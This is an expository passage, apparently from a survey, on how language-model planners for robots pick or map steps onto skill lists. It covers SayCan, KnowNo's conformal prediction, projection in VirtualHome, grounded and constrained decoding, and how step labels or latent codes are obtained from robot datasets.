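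The scores also depend on the labels' wording. PaLM multiplies word probabilities, so long labels tend to score lower than short ones. If every word had a probability of 0.8, a four-word label would score 0.41 and a seven-word label 0.21, even if both skills were equally suitable. For this reason, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, call the probability of a whole sentence a poor scoring function. Ahn and colleagues found that misspelling a label, or writing "a" instead of "an", could also distort the scores. Typing errors in the user's request mattered less, presumably because the same error precedes every label.

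The planner also relied on 17 worked examples in its prompt. In a text-only simulation, it planned 88% of requests correctly with all the examples and 10% with none. Much of the drop came from its failure to end plans by choosing "done". When it didn't have to do this, it got 52% right without examples.

Like any planner with a closed list, SayCan can't select a skill that isn't on it. In response to a spill, it planned to find a sponge, pick it up and bring it to the user. It didn't plan to wipe up the spill, because the skills in the tests covered only moving around, picking things up and putting them down. A reader can't tell from the plan whether bringing a sponge was the best response or only the closest one available. Ahn and colleagues say the system is limited mainly by the range and reliability of its skills.

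### Adding a skill

Engineers can extend the list without retraining the language model. They add the new labels, provide affordance scores and put a few examples in the prompt. Ahn and colleagues did this with skills for opening and closing drawers and for moving objects in and out of them. The planner got the plan right for all 21 requests, and it did no worse on other tasks than before. But the robot completed only 33% of the requests, mainly because it didn't open the drawer wide enough or close it fully.

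For the drawer skills, Ahn and colleagues replaced the learned value function with a rule that every drawer skill is possible whenever the robot is next to the drawer. The affordance scores therefore didn't reflect how often these skills failed, and the planner treated the skills as feasible. An accurate score would have been lower and might have led the planner to choose something else.

Ahn and colleagues also argue that the list makes the robot's decisions easier to interpret, because a person can see the two scores for every option. This helps diagnose mistakes. If the robot tries to pick up a sponge that isn't there, a person can check whether PaLM's probability outweighed a low affordance score or the affordance score was wrong. The scores also accurately show how the system chose, since it picks the option with the highest product of the two. But they don't explain why PaLM preferred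 one label to another, and Ahn and colleagues didn't test whether seeing the scores helped anyone predict or correct the robot.

### Shorter lists with open slots

SayCan's success rates date from 2022 and are weak evidence of what current models can do. SayCan needed a separate label for each combination of an action and an object. Researchers still build robots around closed lists of skills, but many recent lists are much shorter because they often fix only the action.

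The planner in *GT-VLA* (2026), a robot system, issues commands such as PICKUP_FROM(object, location). The skill name comes from a short list and determines which specialised networks control the robot. The object and location are free text, so the planner can name a new object without anyone adding to the list.

*Cortex* (2026) uses 32 skill templates, such as "[Unscrew] [object]". Its planner writes the next step, and a program matches that step to the closest listed skill. On LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated multi-step tasks, the system succeeded 95.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for its executor alone and 91.0% for the same executor with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the planner.

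As with SayCan, most of the improvement doesn't seem to come from the skill list. When another language model graded the planner's individual steps, enforcing the list raised the average score from 7.21 to 7.39, and also giving the planner fuller information about the task raised it to 8.32. In a real 14-step chemistry procedure, the full system succeeded in 65% of 20 trials. When a person chose the steps for the same executor, 75% of trials succeeded, so a quarter failed even with good planning.

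*Learning Diffusion Policy from Primitive Skills for Robot Manipulation* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the list to eight motion phrases: "move up", "move down", "translate", "rotate", "roll", "yaw", "open the gripper" and "close the gripper". A small network called a router picks one phrase for each state. The phrase shapes one part of a diffusion policy, a network that produces movements by starting from random noise and refining it. The policy also receives the camera images and the user's full request, because "move down" doesn't identify the object.

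Adding the choice of skill raised success on LIBERO-Long from 86.0% to 91.5%. Putting each phrase into a sentence of the form "the robot arm is going to…" raised it further, to 93.8%. The training data isn't labeled with the correct phrases, and the router learns only from how well the robot imitates the demonstrations, so nothing requires the router to choose "move up" when the arm moves up. Gu and colleagues show examples where the phrases match the movements well but don't report how often this happens.

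### Planners that ask for help

SayCan always carries out the option with the highest score, even if the runner-up is almost as good. Ren and colleagues built a planner called KnowNo that asks a person in such cases. Suppose a user wants a bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds a fifth, E, for "an option not listed here". The model then gives a probability to each letter. Because it scores a single letter for each option, long options are no longer at a disadvantage.

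To decide when to ask, KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method for choosing a cutoff. Ren and colleagues collected N = 400 situations in which they knew the right answer and recorded the probability p that the model gave it. For a target success rate of 1 − ε, the basic version of the method sorts the N values of 1 − p from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. If this value is q, the planner keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. It acts if one option remains and otherwise asks.

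With 400 situations and a target of 85%, q is the 341st value. Suppose it is 0.75, so the cutoff is 0.25. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.3 (again, invented numbers), both remain and the robot asks which one the user means. If E remains and is the right answer, the person can supply an action that the model didn't propose, which wasn't possible in SayCan.

The drawback is that the robot asks many questions. In an office kitchen, it completed 76% of its tasks and asked for help in 67% of them. Without help, it completed 51%. In a sorting task with several steps, it succeeded in 74% of trials but asked at least one question in 92%. The statistical guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly, that the robot can carry out the chosen action, and that new situations resemble the 400 examples.

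The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the method's statistical assumption is less plausible when decisions come in sequence. Each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps aren't independent. Ren and colleagues deal with this by treating a whole task as one example and using the lowest probability the model gave to a correct step.

Training can make a model ask for help less often. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained a small language model to choose among six actions in the BabyAI grid world, and penalized it when a wrong action stayed above the cutoff alongside the right one. At a target of 95%, the model asked for help on 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training. It finished 49.8% of tasks without any help, up from 41.2%.

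### Lists that grow during use

A person's answer to a question doesn't give the robot a skill it lacks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, tested the effect of a missing skill by removing one that a simulated task required, such as opening a cabinet. Systems with a fixed list then succeeded in 0–10% of trials, depending on the scene. CHASE, which can learn new skills during a task, succeeded in 60–85%.

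When CHASE needs a skill that isn't on its list, a general-purpose model tries to perform the action and uses feedback from failed attempts to improve. The system trains a new policy on the parts of these attempts that worked, then tests it with different objects and starting positions. The skill goes on the list only if the policy passes. Ahn and colleagues also tested their learned skills before adding them to SayCan, but the standard they describe is performing better than earlier versions, whereas CHASE sets its pass criteria in advance.

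Learning to open a drawer or cabinet or to remove a lid took up to 30 minutes, and learning to lift an object out of the way took up to 40. In later tests, when the list no longer changed, the learned skills worked at least 70% of the time. The study reports only these three types of learned skill, so it doesn't show how well the method would work for a list as long as SayCan's.

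## Writing a plan freely and mapping each step to a permitted action

CHASE starts with a list of skills and adds to it. Huang and colleagues, in their 2022 study of projection, instead kept the list fixed and let the planner write freely. They wanted to know whether language models had already learned enough about everyday tasks to plan them without further training.

They tested this in VirtualHome, a simulated household where a character carries out programs such as "walk to kitchen, open fridge, grab milk". The simulator has 42 basic actions, and combining them with the objects they apply to gives 47,522 permitted steps. SayCan's method would need the language model to score all of these each time it chose a step. Projection takes much less computation, because the system can compute a vector for each permitted step once, in advance.

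### One step of the algorithm

The prompt contains one worked example. The system has 204 tasks with plans written by people, and it picks the task whose name is most similar to the new one. For "apply lotion", it picks "shave". The planning model, either GPT-3 or Codex, then samples one or more phrases for the next step. A smaller language model turns these phrases into vectors and compares them with the vectors of the permitted steps. The score of a permitted step a is:

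score(a) = max over phrases p of [cos(f(p), f(a)) + β · L(p)]

Here f maps a phrase to its vector, and the cosine is close to 1 when two phrases have similar vectors. L(p) is the average log-probability per token that the planning model assigned to the phrase. It is never positive, and it lowers the score more for less likely phrases. The weight β was 0.3.

Suppose the task is to get a glass of milk and the character has walked to the kitchen. The model samples two phrases, "take the milk out of the fridge" with L = −0.5 and "open the refrigerator" with L = −0.9. Multiplying by 0.3 gives penalties of 0.15 and 0.27. With invented similarities, three of the permitted steps might score as follows:

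| Permitted step | Similarity to "take the milk out of the fridge" | Similarity to "open the refrigerator" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| open fridge | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| put milk in fridge | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| grab milk | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The mapping selects "open fridge" because of the second phrase. If the model had sampled only the first, the mapping would have selected "put milk in fridge", the opposite of what the model wrote.

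The system adds "open fridge" to the plan and to the prompt, so the model writes its next phrase as a continuation of the permitted step. The plan ends when the best score falls below a threshold or when more than half the samples are empty. Huang and colleagues tried thresholds of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. In the example, a threshold of 0.8 would end the plan before the character opened the fridge.

### More plans ran, but fewer looked right

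The test used 88 tasks that were not among the examples. The executability score is an average over seven simulated homes. To measure correctness, ten people read each plan and answered yes or no to whether its steps could complete the task in any reasonable scenario.

| Source of the plan | Executable (%) | Judged correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, free | 7.79 | 77.86 |
| GPT-3 175B, mapped | 73.05 | 66.13 |
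| Codex 12B, free | 18.07 | 64.87 |
| Codex 12B, mapped | 78.57 | 54.88 |
| GPT-3 13B, fine-tuned on VirtualHome plans | 66.07 | 64.92 |
| People | 100.00 | 70.05 |

Mapping made far more plans executable, but correctness fell by about 12 points for GPT-3 and 10 for Codex. The standard errors across annotators were between 5 and 9 points, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, the annotators rated plans from all the methods without knowing which method had produced each one, and the drop was similar for both models.

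The people in the last row wrote their plans in a graphical editor that allowed only VirtualHome's own actions. Free GPT-3 had no such limit, which may be why its plans looked better than theirs. Mapped GPT-3 had the same limit as the people and came within 4 points of their score. Some of the loss in correctness therefore probably comes from VirtualHome's limited set of actions and would remain even with perfect mapping.

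The fine-tuning results suggest that plans can become more executable without becoming less correct. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 13B produced executable plans 26% of the time and correct plans 49% of the time, and both rates rose after it. But fine-tuning requires training data from the particular environment, which projection was meant to avoid.

High executability can also be misleading. GPT-2 1.5B produced executable plans 39% of the time, five times as often as GPT-3 175B, largely because the smaller model repeated the example in its prompt regardless of the task.

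The full method changes more than the mapping, so Huang and colleagues also removed its parts one at a time:

| Version | Codex 12B, executable (%) | GPT-3 175B, executable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.57 | 73.05 |
| No mapping | 31.49 | 36.04 |
| Fixed example instead of a similar one | 50.86 | 60.82 |
| Mapping only after the whole plan is written | 55.19 | 40.10 |

Mapping has the largest effect, but even without mapping, a well-chosen example raises GPT-3's score from 8% to 36%. Mapping each step before writing the next also helps a lot. The annotators didn't rate these partial versions, so the experiment can't separate mapping's effect on correctness from that of changing the example.

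The choice of model for comparing phrases mattered less. Four versions of two sentence encoders gave executability between 68% and 79%, while averaging older word vectors gave 47%.

Even with the full method, more than a fifth of plans could not be executed. Mapping guarantees that each step is in the right format, but it doesn't check whether the step is possible at that moment. In one mapped plan for giving milk to a cat, the agent opens the fridge, touches the milk and pours it into a bowl without picking it up.

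### How the meaning gets lost

Huang and colleagues found two main sources of error. One was compound steps, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", which involve several actions. The mapping can return only one action, so it loses part of the step. The other was stopping too early, partly because VirtualHome lacks some of the necessary actions and nothing on the list is similar enough. For example, a mapped plan for washing dirty dishes ends after turning on the tap and picking up a plate. Mapping shortened GPT-3's plans from 9.7 steps to 7.4 on average. Codex's plans stayed at about seven steps but still became less correct, so early stopping can't fully explain the loss of correctness.

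The closest permitted step can also be the wrong action or involve the wrong object. In the published samples, the mapped plan for "hang pictures" is instead a sensible plan for hanging up keys, which it takes from a table and puts on a hanger. A person's plan for the same task puts the object "drawing" on the wall. Since each mapped step goes into the prompt, one wrong object can redirect all the later steps.

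Some odd steps may come from GPT-3 rather than from the mapping. The mapped plan for "put on your shoes" is to find the shoes, turn to them, point at them and wash them. The plans for brushing teeth, picking up toys and grabbing things use the same four verbs in the same order, which suggests that GPT-3 may have copied the pattern from an example. Readers can't check this, because the samples show free and mapped plans from separate runs and omit the phrases that the mapping replaced.

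For the same reason, a system that uses projection should show its user both the original and mapped text of each step. The mapped text is a better guide to what will happen because the executor receives it, while the original is better evidence of what the planner was trying to do. If users see only the mapped step, "put milk in fridge", the planner seems to have misunderstood the task, and if they see only the original, "take the milk out of the fridge", they will expect the wrong action. The original steps also don't form a separate plan, since the model wrote each one after seeing the mapped versions of the earlier steps.

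Showing the similarity score would help users find doubtful replacements, but a replacement with a high score can still be wrong because two sentences can have similar vectors and opposite meanings.

### Checking the words as the model writes them

Projection corrects a phrase after the model has finished it. *Grounded Decoding*, whose first author also led the projection study, intervenes at each token, which is a word or part of a word. It multiplies the language model's probability for the next token by a grounding score, which rates how well the instruction so far fits the robot's situation:

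P(w₁ … w_N | request, s) ∝ Πₙ P(wₙ | request, w₁ … wₙ₋₁) · G(w₁ … wₙ | s)

Here s is the state of the world and G is the grounding score. Suppose the instruction so far is "pick up the", and the language model gives "red" a probability of 0.5 and "blue" 0.3. If another block is sitting on the red one, G might be 0.1 for "red" and 0.8 for "blue". The products are 0.05 and 0.24, so the planner writes "blue".

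SayCan also multiplies a language score by a feasibility score, but only for complete labels on a list. Here, G must score unfinished instructions. It should give "pick up" a high score if the robot can pick up anything, and the score should depend on the object only once the instruction names one. The score can come from the executor's estimates, an object detector or a hand-written rule, such as one that penalises any instruction containing "knife".

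On simulated tabletop tasks that involved arranging letters and were not among the prompt's examples, the planner succeeded 19% of the time without grounding and 37% with it. Adding beam search, which keeps several partial sentences as candidates instead of choosing one token at a time, raised this to 41%. In a separate comparison, grounding succeeded 50% of the time without beam search and 60% with it, while SayCan succeeded 64% of the time. SayCan processed about 114 times as many tokens as the version without beam search and 26 times as many as the version with it. Checking the words during writing therefore took much less computation than SayCan but succeeded somewhat less often.

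The real-kitchen test is weaker evidence for free-form instructions because the system chose the robot's actions by scoring SayCan's fixed list. It used grounding only before that, while the language model reasoned about the request, for instance to work out which fruit was available. This setup raised correct planning on ambiguous requests from 33% to 58% and made no difference on requests that named the object.

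A low grounding score makes an instruction unlikely but doesn't forbid it. Grammar-constrained decoding restricts the model's output to a formal grammar, so it can't produce an instruction that the grammar excludes.

### Valid plans that achieve nothing

Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Ctrl*, measured what different constraints do to the same planner. They used Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on 342 VirtualHome tasks with a goal that the simulator can check:

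| Method | Task achieved (%) | Plan ran to the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 21.3 | 23.6 |
| Grammar only | 1.4 | 97.3 |
| Grammar, preconditions and goal, blocking dead ends | 81.7 | 87.5 |
| The same constraints, with lookahead | 90.4 | 97.7 |
| Preconditions and goal, searched without a language model | 83.8 | 93.1 |

When only the grammar was enforced, nearly every plan ran without errors but almost none completed the task, because the model tended to write the shortest well-formed plan. Huang and colleagues found a much less extreme version of this trade-off. The *ORDER* benchmark for robot planning had a similar problem with a full grammar.

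*Constrained Decoding* (2026) is more favourable to constraints in general. It argues that, for a given piece of reasoning, constraining the final answer usually improves it, but constraining the reasoning itself helps only under a further condition. The grammar-only result in VirtualHome is an exception to the first claim.

Meta-Ctrl goes beyond the grammar by tracking the state of the house as the plan unfolds. It treats each complete action, such as opening the dishwasher, as a single symbol, and a second set of rules checks these symbols for preconditions and the goal. Keeping the two sets of rules separate cuts the memory needed for a typical task from 107 terabytes to 1.6 gigabytes. The lookahead then weights each token by an estimate of how likely the rest of the plan is to satisfy all the rules:

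P(next token | rules) ∝ P(next token) · P(rules satisfied | plan so far and next token)

This has the same form as Grounded Decoding, but the second factor concerns the whole remaining plan. Blocking dead ends only rules out tokens that leave no way to finish.

In the last row of the table, a search that used the rules without a language model completed 84% of the tasks, so Llama added about 7 points. The rules include a formal description of the goal, which a user who types "make breakfast" doesn't supply. The 90% result therefore doesn't show how well the method would handle the open-ended requests in the 2022 study.

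On BEHAVIOR, another household benchmark, the prompts contained much less of the information needed to write the rules. With the constraints, 90% of gpt-oss-20B's plans ran, up from 51%, but its task success stayed at 40%. The rules also rejected 17% of the benchmark's own correct plans.

Preconditions alone can be enough when tasks are short. Albinhassan and colleagues used token restrictions that limited Qwen3.5-27B to actions possible at each moment but didn't include the goal. This raised its success from 61.0% to 98.5% in VirtualHome, but only from 15.4% to 32.3% in ALFWorld, a household simulator with longer tasks. The longest successful plans had 8 actions in VirtualHome and 30 in ALFWorld, and a longer plan offers more chances to take a possible step that doesn't bring the agent closer to the goal.

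Formal rules also have weaknesses, and a language model can make up for some of them. In *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (2025), a four-legged robot completed all its pick-and-place tasks when a symbolic planner supervised a language model. It completed 50% with the language model alone and 30% with the symbolic planner alone.

### Does the gap persist?

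The strongest models now have little trouble writing executable plans for VirtualHome. Yidou-Weng and colleagues list baselines for the same 342 tasks, in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, wrote plans that ran 81% of the time without constrained decoding. GPT-4o achieved the goal in 72% of tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 76%. In 2022, freely written plans from GPT-3 ran 8% of the time.

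The comparison somewhat favors the newer models, because their prompts described the objects in the house and their states, while GPT-3's prompt had one example and nothing about the house. The measure of correctness also changed, from people's opinions of the text to a check of the final state. A plan must now run to count as successful, so plans that look right but don't run, the pattern seen earlier, are simply counted as failures.

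The gap remains for smaller models. Qwen3-8B's plans ran 58% of the time in the same test. In *Structured Self-Consistency* (2026), two 7-billion-parameter models completed 14% and 32% of VirtualHome tasks before the study's method improved their results. Planning from images is also harder. In *CausGround* (2026), three Qwen3.5 models that had to work out the state of the house from pictures succeeded in 25% of tasks on average. Giving them preconditions and effects learned from earlier attempts raised this to 53%, without restricting which words they could write.

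Strong models can also fail when they write in an unfamiliar format. *Authoring for Living Worlds* (2026) had language models write scripts for simulated scenes with several characters. GPT-5 had the rules in its prompt and worked in stages, with a check after each one. Its stories were coherent, but none of its scripts ran. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, had to build its scripts through tools that rejected invalid steps, and 20 of its 25 scripts ran.

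For the newest models, the larger problem is plans that run but still fail. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, tested ten models without adding constraints of their own. Claude Opus 5.5 solved only 15 of the 21 tasks from VirtualHome, one of the easier sources of planning tasks. In a robot-arm simulator where the models wrote control code, 65 attempts hit an execution error. The models got their code running again in 62 of those attempts but completed the task in only three.

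One household task was to clean some soap and put it in the bath. The goal required placing the soap in "BathtubBasin", the part of the bath that holds things. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash placed it in "Bathtub" instead, which the simulator accepted, and met one of the three goal conditions. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake, then moved the soap to the basin. Both placements were permitted actions, so a check of grammar and preconditions would not have caught the mistake.

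## Where lists of instructions come from

VirtualHome's programmers wrote its list of permitted actions when they built the simulator. An agent that learns from recordings of behaviour has no such list. A recording is a long run of small actions, without labels showing where each step begins and ends or what to call it. People can write these labels, or a model can infer most of them from a small number of examples. The agent can also learn numbered codes, which researchers then match to words. The choice of method affects how much work the list takes to make and how far a reader can trust the words in a plan.

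### Labels that people write

ALFRED is a set of simulated homes with 120 rooms and 8,055 recorded demonstrations of household tasks. People described the demonstrations in English after they were recorded. *Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language* (Sharma, Torralba and Andreas, 2021) reports 25,743 of these descriptions, about three per demonstration, and uses them to train a planner.

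ALFRED's labels can be trusted because people matched them to existing recordings. In MiniRTS, one player wrote an instruction first, and a second player acted on it. A bad instruction in MiniRTS therefore led to bad play, while a mistaken label in ALFRED doesn't change the recording.

People who write instructions after a demonstration can also mention details that aren't available to a planner in advance. An instruction for finding an apple might begin "Go straight and turn to the right of the fridge", which doesn't help a planner in an unfamiliar house. Sharma and colleagues therefore replaced the navigation instructions with short ones such as "Find the apple" and "Go to the microwave". They took the object names from formal plans stored with the demonstrations, so some of their training labels came from a template rather than a person.

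Even an accurate description can make a poor instruction. Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, found instructions in ALFRED to store a knife in a microwave, and to put a potato in the refrigerator, close the door, open it and take the potato out again. A planner trained on these labels learns to treat such tasks as normal requests.

### How few instructions robot datasets contain

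ALFRED's language is unusually varied for a robot dataset. Wanna and colleagues counted the sentences and words in several datasets. Researchers use the first five in the table to train or test vision-language-action models. ALFRED and SCOUT, which records people talking to a robot as they direct it around a building, put more emphasis on language.

| Dataset | Sentences | Different sentences | Different words |
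|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 3.7 million | 577 | 49 |
| TacoPlay | 214,000 | 403 | 74 |
| LIBERO | 6,500 | 112 | 79 |
| BRIDGE | 864,000 | 11,693 | 1,189 |
| Language Table | 7.0 million | 127,370 | 928 |
| SCOUT | 23,000 | 8,795 | 1,631 |
| ALFRED | 162,000 | 126,005 | 2,627 |

In each of the first five, fewer than 2% of the sentences are distinct. That percentage is low mainly because each command goes with many recordings, so the absolute counts are more informative. RT-1, a large collection of kitchen demonstrations, has 577 different commands, hardly more than the 551 skills on SayCan's list. Its 49 words include six verbs (pick, place, move, open, close and knock). They don't include "not", "if", "then" or even "the".

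Some ordinary combinations of those words are missing too. In RT-1, the robot often picks up a banana but never moves one, and it rarely knocks over anything but cans. Wanna and colleagues worry that if an object almost always goes with the same action, a network may learn to act on the object and ignore the verb. Across all the datasets, fewer than 2% of instructions contain a negation or a condition. Wanna and colleagues didn't train any robots on the data, so they didn't measure how much harm the narrow language does.

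Still, the counts matter for any planner that writes freely. For example, such a planner might send "pick up the apple that is not bruised" to an executor whose robot data came only from RT-1. If the executor started out as a pretrained language model, it may have some grasp of "not", but none of its robot training connected that word to a movement. In practice the executor reliably follows only a limited set of instructions, and the planner doesn't have a list of them, whereas SayCan's planner can only choose instructions from its list.

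The planner can solve part of this problem. It can look at the apples, work out which one isn't bruised, and write "pick green apple". Wanna and colleagues similarly suggest that conditions may matter less to the executor when a separate language model does the planning. Such planning doesn't help when the missing words describe the movement itself, as with "slowly" or "by the handle". For those, the executor needs more varied training commands, which some later projects generate with a model.

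A dataset with more recordings can have less varied language. BRIDGE has less than a quarter as many sentences as RT-1 but 24 times as many different words. Its vocabulary includes "brinjal" for eggplant and "kadai" for a type of pan, which someone writing templates would probably not have thought of.

### Labels that a model infers

Writing descriptions takes people time, so Sharma and colleagues tested how many a planner needs. They gave their system 2,000 examples with written steps and 19,000 with only a goal and a recording. The system's planner turns a goal such as "slice a tomato" into a series of sentences, and its executor carries out each sentence until it produces a stop signal.

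To learn from an unlabelled recording, the system has to fill in both the sentences and the places where one step gives way to the next. With I for the planner and E for the executor, as before, it looks for the sentences m and the cuts that make this product large:

Πₛ I(mₛ | goal, m₁ … mₛ₋₁) · E(actions in segment s, then stop | mₛ, observations)

The planner's term favours sentences that make a sensible plan for the goal, while the executor's term favours ones that fit the actions. The system can't search over both at once, so it alternates.

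First it keeps the sentences fixed and moves the cuts. Take a recording with four actions (forward, turn left, forward, pick up) and two labels, "Find the apple" and "pick up the apple". There are three places to cut. With invented probabilities, the executor might score them like this:

| Cut after | First part, given "Find the apple" | Second part, given "pick up the apple" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
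| action 1 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| action 2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| action 3 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.240 |

The system chooses the third cut. A typical ALFRED recording has about 50 actions, which can be divided into ten steps in some two billion ways. The system avoids trying them all by using dynamic programming. It finds the best way to divide each opening stretch of the recording and builds longer solutions from shorter ones, which takes about 25,000 comparisons at most.

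Next it keeps the cuts fixed and chooses new sentences. A separate network, first trained on the 2,000 annotated examples, proposes a sentence for each segment from the goal, the segment's actions and the actions that follow. Human-written labels stay unchanged. The system then retrains all its networks on the completed data and repeats the cycle. The first round has no trained executor to place the cuts, so a simple statistical model groups the actions into three recurring patterns and cuts wherever the pattern changes. This alone put 87.9% of actions in the right place.

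The researchers then measured how often the predicted actions for a step exactly matched the recorded ones, ignoring which object the agent selected on screen:

| Training | Steps matched (%) |
|---|---|
| 10% annotated, the other recordings' steps not inferred | 52 |
| 10% annotated, the rest inferred | 56 |
| 100% annotated | 58 |
| True cuts supplied | 65 |
| 10% annotated, the rest inferred, no language pretraining | 49 |

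Most of the improvement comes from the first 2,000 annotations. Inferring the rest adds four points, and replacing the inferred sentences with human ones adds two more. Supplying the correct places to divide the recordings gives a score seven points higher than full annotation, so wrong divisions reduce performance more than the lack of human wording does.

These scores come from single steps. In the running simulator, the fully annotated version completed 53% of steps, the 10% version did about as well, and an agent without a planner completed 25%. But the 10% version finished no whole tasks, largely because walking to the right place is hard. Even the fully annotated version completed only 15% of walking steps. The 10% version completed 16.1% of tasks with a navigation module borrowed from another system, and 40.4% with a route planner that had full information about the house. In a version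 of ALFRED where the agent could teleport and the recordings were only nine actions long, most of the advantage of naming the steps disappeared. The two-level agent scored 55.6% and the agent without a planner 53.6%.

An inferred label is the system's prediction of what an annotator would have written. Nobody compared these predictions with the recordings on a large scale. Sharma and colleagues show one recording with ten sensible labels but don't give an error rate. The labelling network doesn't receive the camera images, because adding them didn't make it more accurate. It can infer from the actions that the agent picked up a knife, but not the knife's colour.

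The planner has the same limitation. Given the goal "slice a heated apple", it included the step "pick up the yellow knife that is on the counter", although its only input was text and it had no information about any knife. Annotators often mention colours and places, and the planner's output follows the same pattern. A reader could easily mistake "yellow" for something the agent had observed. For "clean and cool a carrot", the plan begins "Find the lettuce" and then switches to the carrot. Nothing prevents such errors, because this planner writes word by word and its labels are examples to imitate, not a list to choose from.

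### Codes that get their words afterwards

Garg, Vaidyanath and colleagues (2022), in *LISA*, don't ask anyone to label the steps. Their agent learns a small set of codes, each a vector of 16 numbers, from recordings that have one sentence for the whole task. The planner reads the sentence and the observations so far and produces a vector z̃. The system then replaces it with the nearest code:

z = the code zₖ with the smallest distance ‖z̃ − zₖ‖

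In two dimensions, if the planner produced (0.8, 0.3) and the codes were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the executor would get (1, 0), the nearer code. It keeps that code for ten time steps and never receives the sentence. To imitate the recordings well, the agent has to encode what matters in the sentence in its choice of codes. Training also moves each code and the vectors assigned to it towards each other.

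One test used LOReL, a simulated robot arm with a drawer, a faucet and two mugs. Its 50,000 recordings show an agent acting more or less at random, and each was given a description afterwards. Garg and colleagues report that crowd workers wrote the descriptions, but Jiang, Wang and Lu (2025), in *Discrete Latent Plans via Semantic Skill Abstractions*, report that a program generated them. Using 20 codes and camera images, LISA succeeded in 40% of attempts at six familiar tasks, compared with 15% for a similar agent without codes.

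A reader can't tell what a code such as number 14 means, so Garg and colleagues made word clouds for the codes after training. They ran the agent on test instructions, recorded which codes it used, and matched each code with every word of the instruction. If the agent uses codes 14 and 2 for "close drawer and turn faucet right", both codes get all six words. They acknowledge that this makes the clouds noisy. The noise is worse in the BabyAI grid world, where most instructions share the same few words.

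The word cloud for code 14 suggests closing the drawer, and they tested this connection more directly. They started with the drawer wide open and gave the agent various commands. It used code 14 in all 20 runs for "close drawer", "close container" and "push drawer". It never used the code for eight other commands about the drawer, such as "open drawer", or for four about closing or pushing something else. When they made the agent use only code 14 for an entire episode, it usually closed the drawer. These results are good evidence that the words fit this code.

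The same may not be true of the others. The word cloud for another code suggests turning the faucet left, but LISA never succeeded at that task in the task-by-task results. Garg and colleagues also tried choosing codes by hand from their clouds. In one published attempt, the arm closed the drawer and then pulled it open again while trying to turn the faucet. They explain that a code's effect depends on both the instruction and what the agent has already done, and the cloud covers only the instruction.

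LISA learns its planner and its codes together, which can make training unstable. Jiang, Wang and Lu found that the released program ended up using few of its codes. After repairing it, they got 38.6% on LOReL with the exact state of the scene as input, well below the 66.7% that Garg and colleagues had reported.

The LADS system learns its codes mainly from behaviour. An encoder turns the next few recorded steps into one of 20 codes, and the executor has to reproduce the actions from that code. The planner then learns to predict which code the encoder chose, given the instruction and what has happened so far. It gives each code a probability, so when a task allows two next steps, it can assign probability to both. A planner that outputs a vector, as LISA's does, may produce one halfway between two suitable codes and end up selecting a third code that fits neither step.

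Another term in the training objective connects the codes to language. It rewards the system when a recording's sequence of codes matches that recording's description better than the descriptions of other recordings. When LADS worked from camera images, it succeeded in 52.5% of attempts at the familiar tasks with this term and 6.2% without it. When it was given exact states, it succeeded in 68.3% with the term's weight set to zero. In that case, the instruction still guided the planner's choice of code, but language played no part in forming the codes. Whether language shapes the codes can therefore depend on one setting, which a user wouldn't see in the word clouds.

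The clouds can also be less precise than the codes. Four of LADS's codes go with "open drawer". When the researchers ran each one separately, three moved the arm towards the drawer by different paths, and the fourth moved it the opposite way. They suspect the fourth pulls the drawer open once the gripper is holding the handle. A log that printed "open drawer" for all four would not distinguish reaching from pulling.

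No annotator confirms what a code means, as one does for a sentence. A word cloud shows when the agent used a code, but a person has to run the code to learn what it does, as Garg and colleagues did with number 14. However, the codes need no labels for individual steps, and making them discrete doesn't reduce performance much. LISA scored 47% with codes and 51% with unrestricted vectors on BabyAI's hardest level, and 66.7% with codes and 60.0% with vectors on LOReL with exact states.

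### Adding a description before the skill

All of these systems learn from a fixed set of recordings. In *Uni-Skill*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a robot system that can detect during planning that it lacks a skill. It starts with a few basic skills, such as picking up and placing. For each request, a vision-language model receives the image, the instruction and descriptions of the available skills, and judges whether those skills are enough. If they aren't, it writes descriptions of new ones. For example, it might add wiping when asked to clean a desk. The planner then writes a short program that can call both old and new skills.

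At this point the new skill has a name and a description but no movements. To find movements for it, Xie and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, process 350 hours of existing robot video. The model described the steps in each video, gave each step a skill description and marked where the step began and ended. This produced a library of over 10,000 clips with 1,659 different descriptions, arranged by verb. The top level has 106 groups from VerbNet, a dictionary that classifies English verbs by meaning and grammar. Below each group are individual verbs, then verbs with objects, then clips.

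The system looks up the new description in this library and retrieves clips whose setting resembles the robot's own. It draws the path of the robot's hand on the first image of each clip. A model uses these paths as examples when it proposes points for the hand to pass through in the new scene, so no person has to demonstrate the skill.

Uni-Skill succeeded 41% of the time on ten simulated tasks that the basic skills didn't cover, such as closing a laptop or unplugging a charger. MOKA, an earlier system in which a model plans movements by marking points on an image, succeeded 10% of the time, and a planner limited to the basic skills 1%. Uni-Skill's success rate ranged from 68% for lowering a toilet seat to 5% for watering plants. It averaged 42% on eight tasks that the basic skills did cover, so its new skills were about as reliable as the ones it started with, although the tasks differ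 in difficulty.

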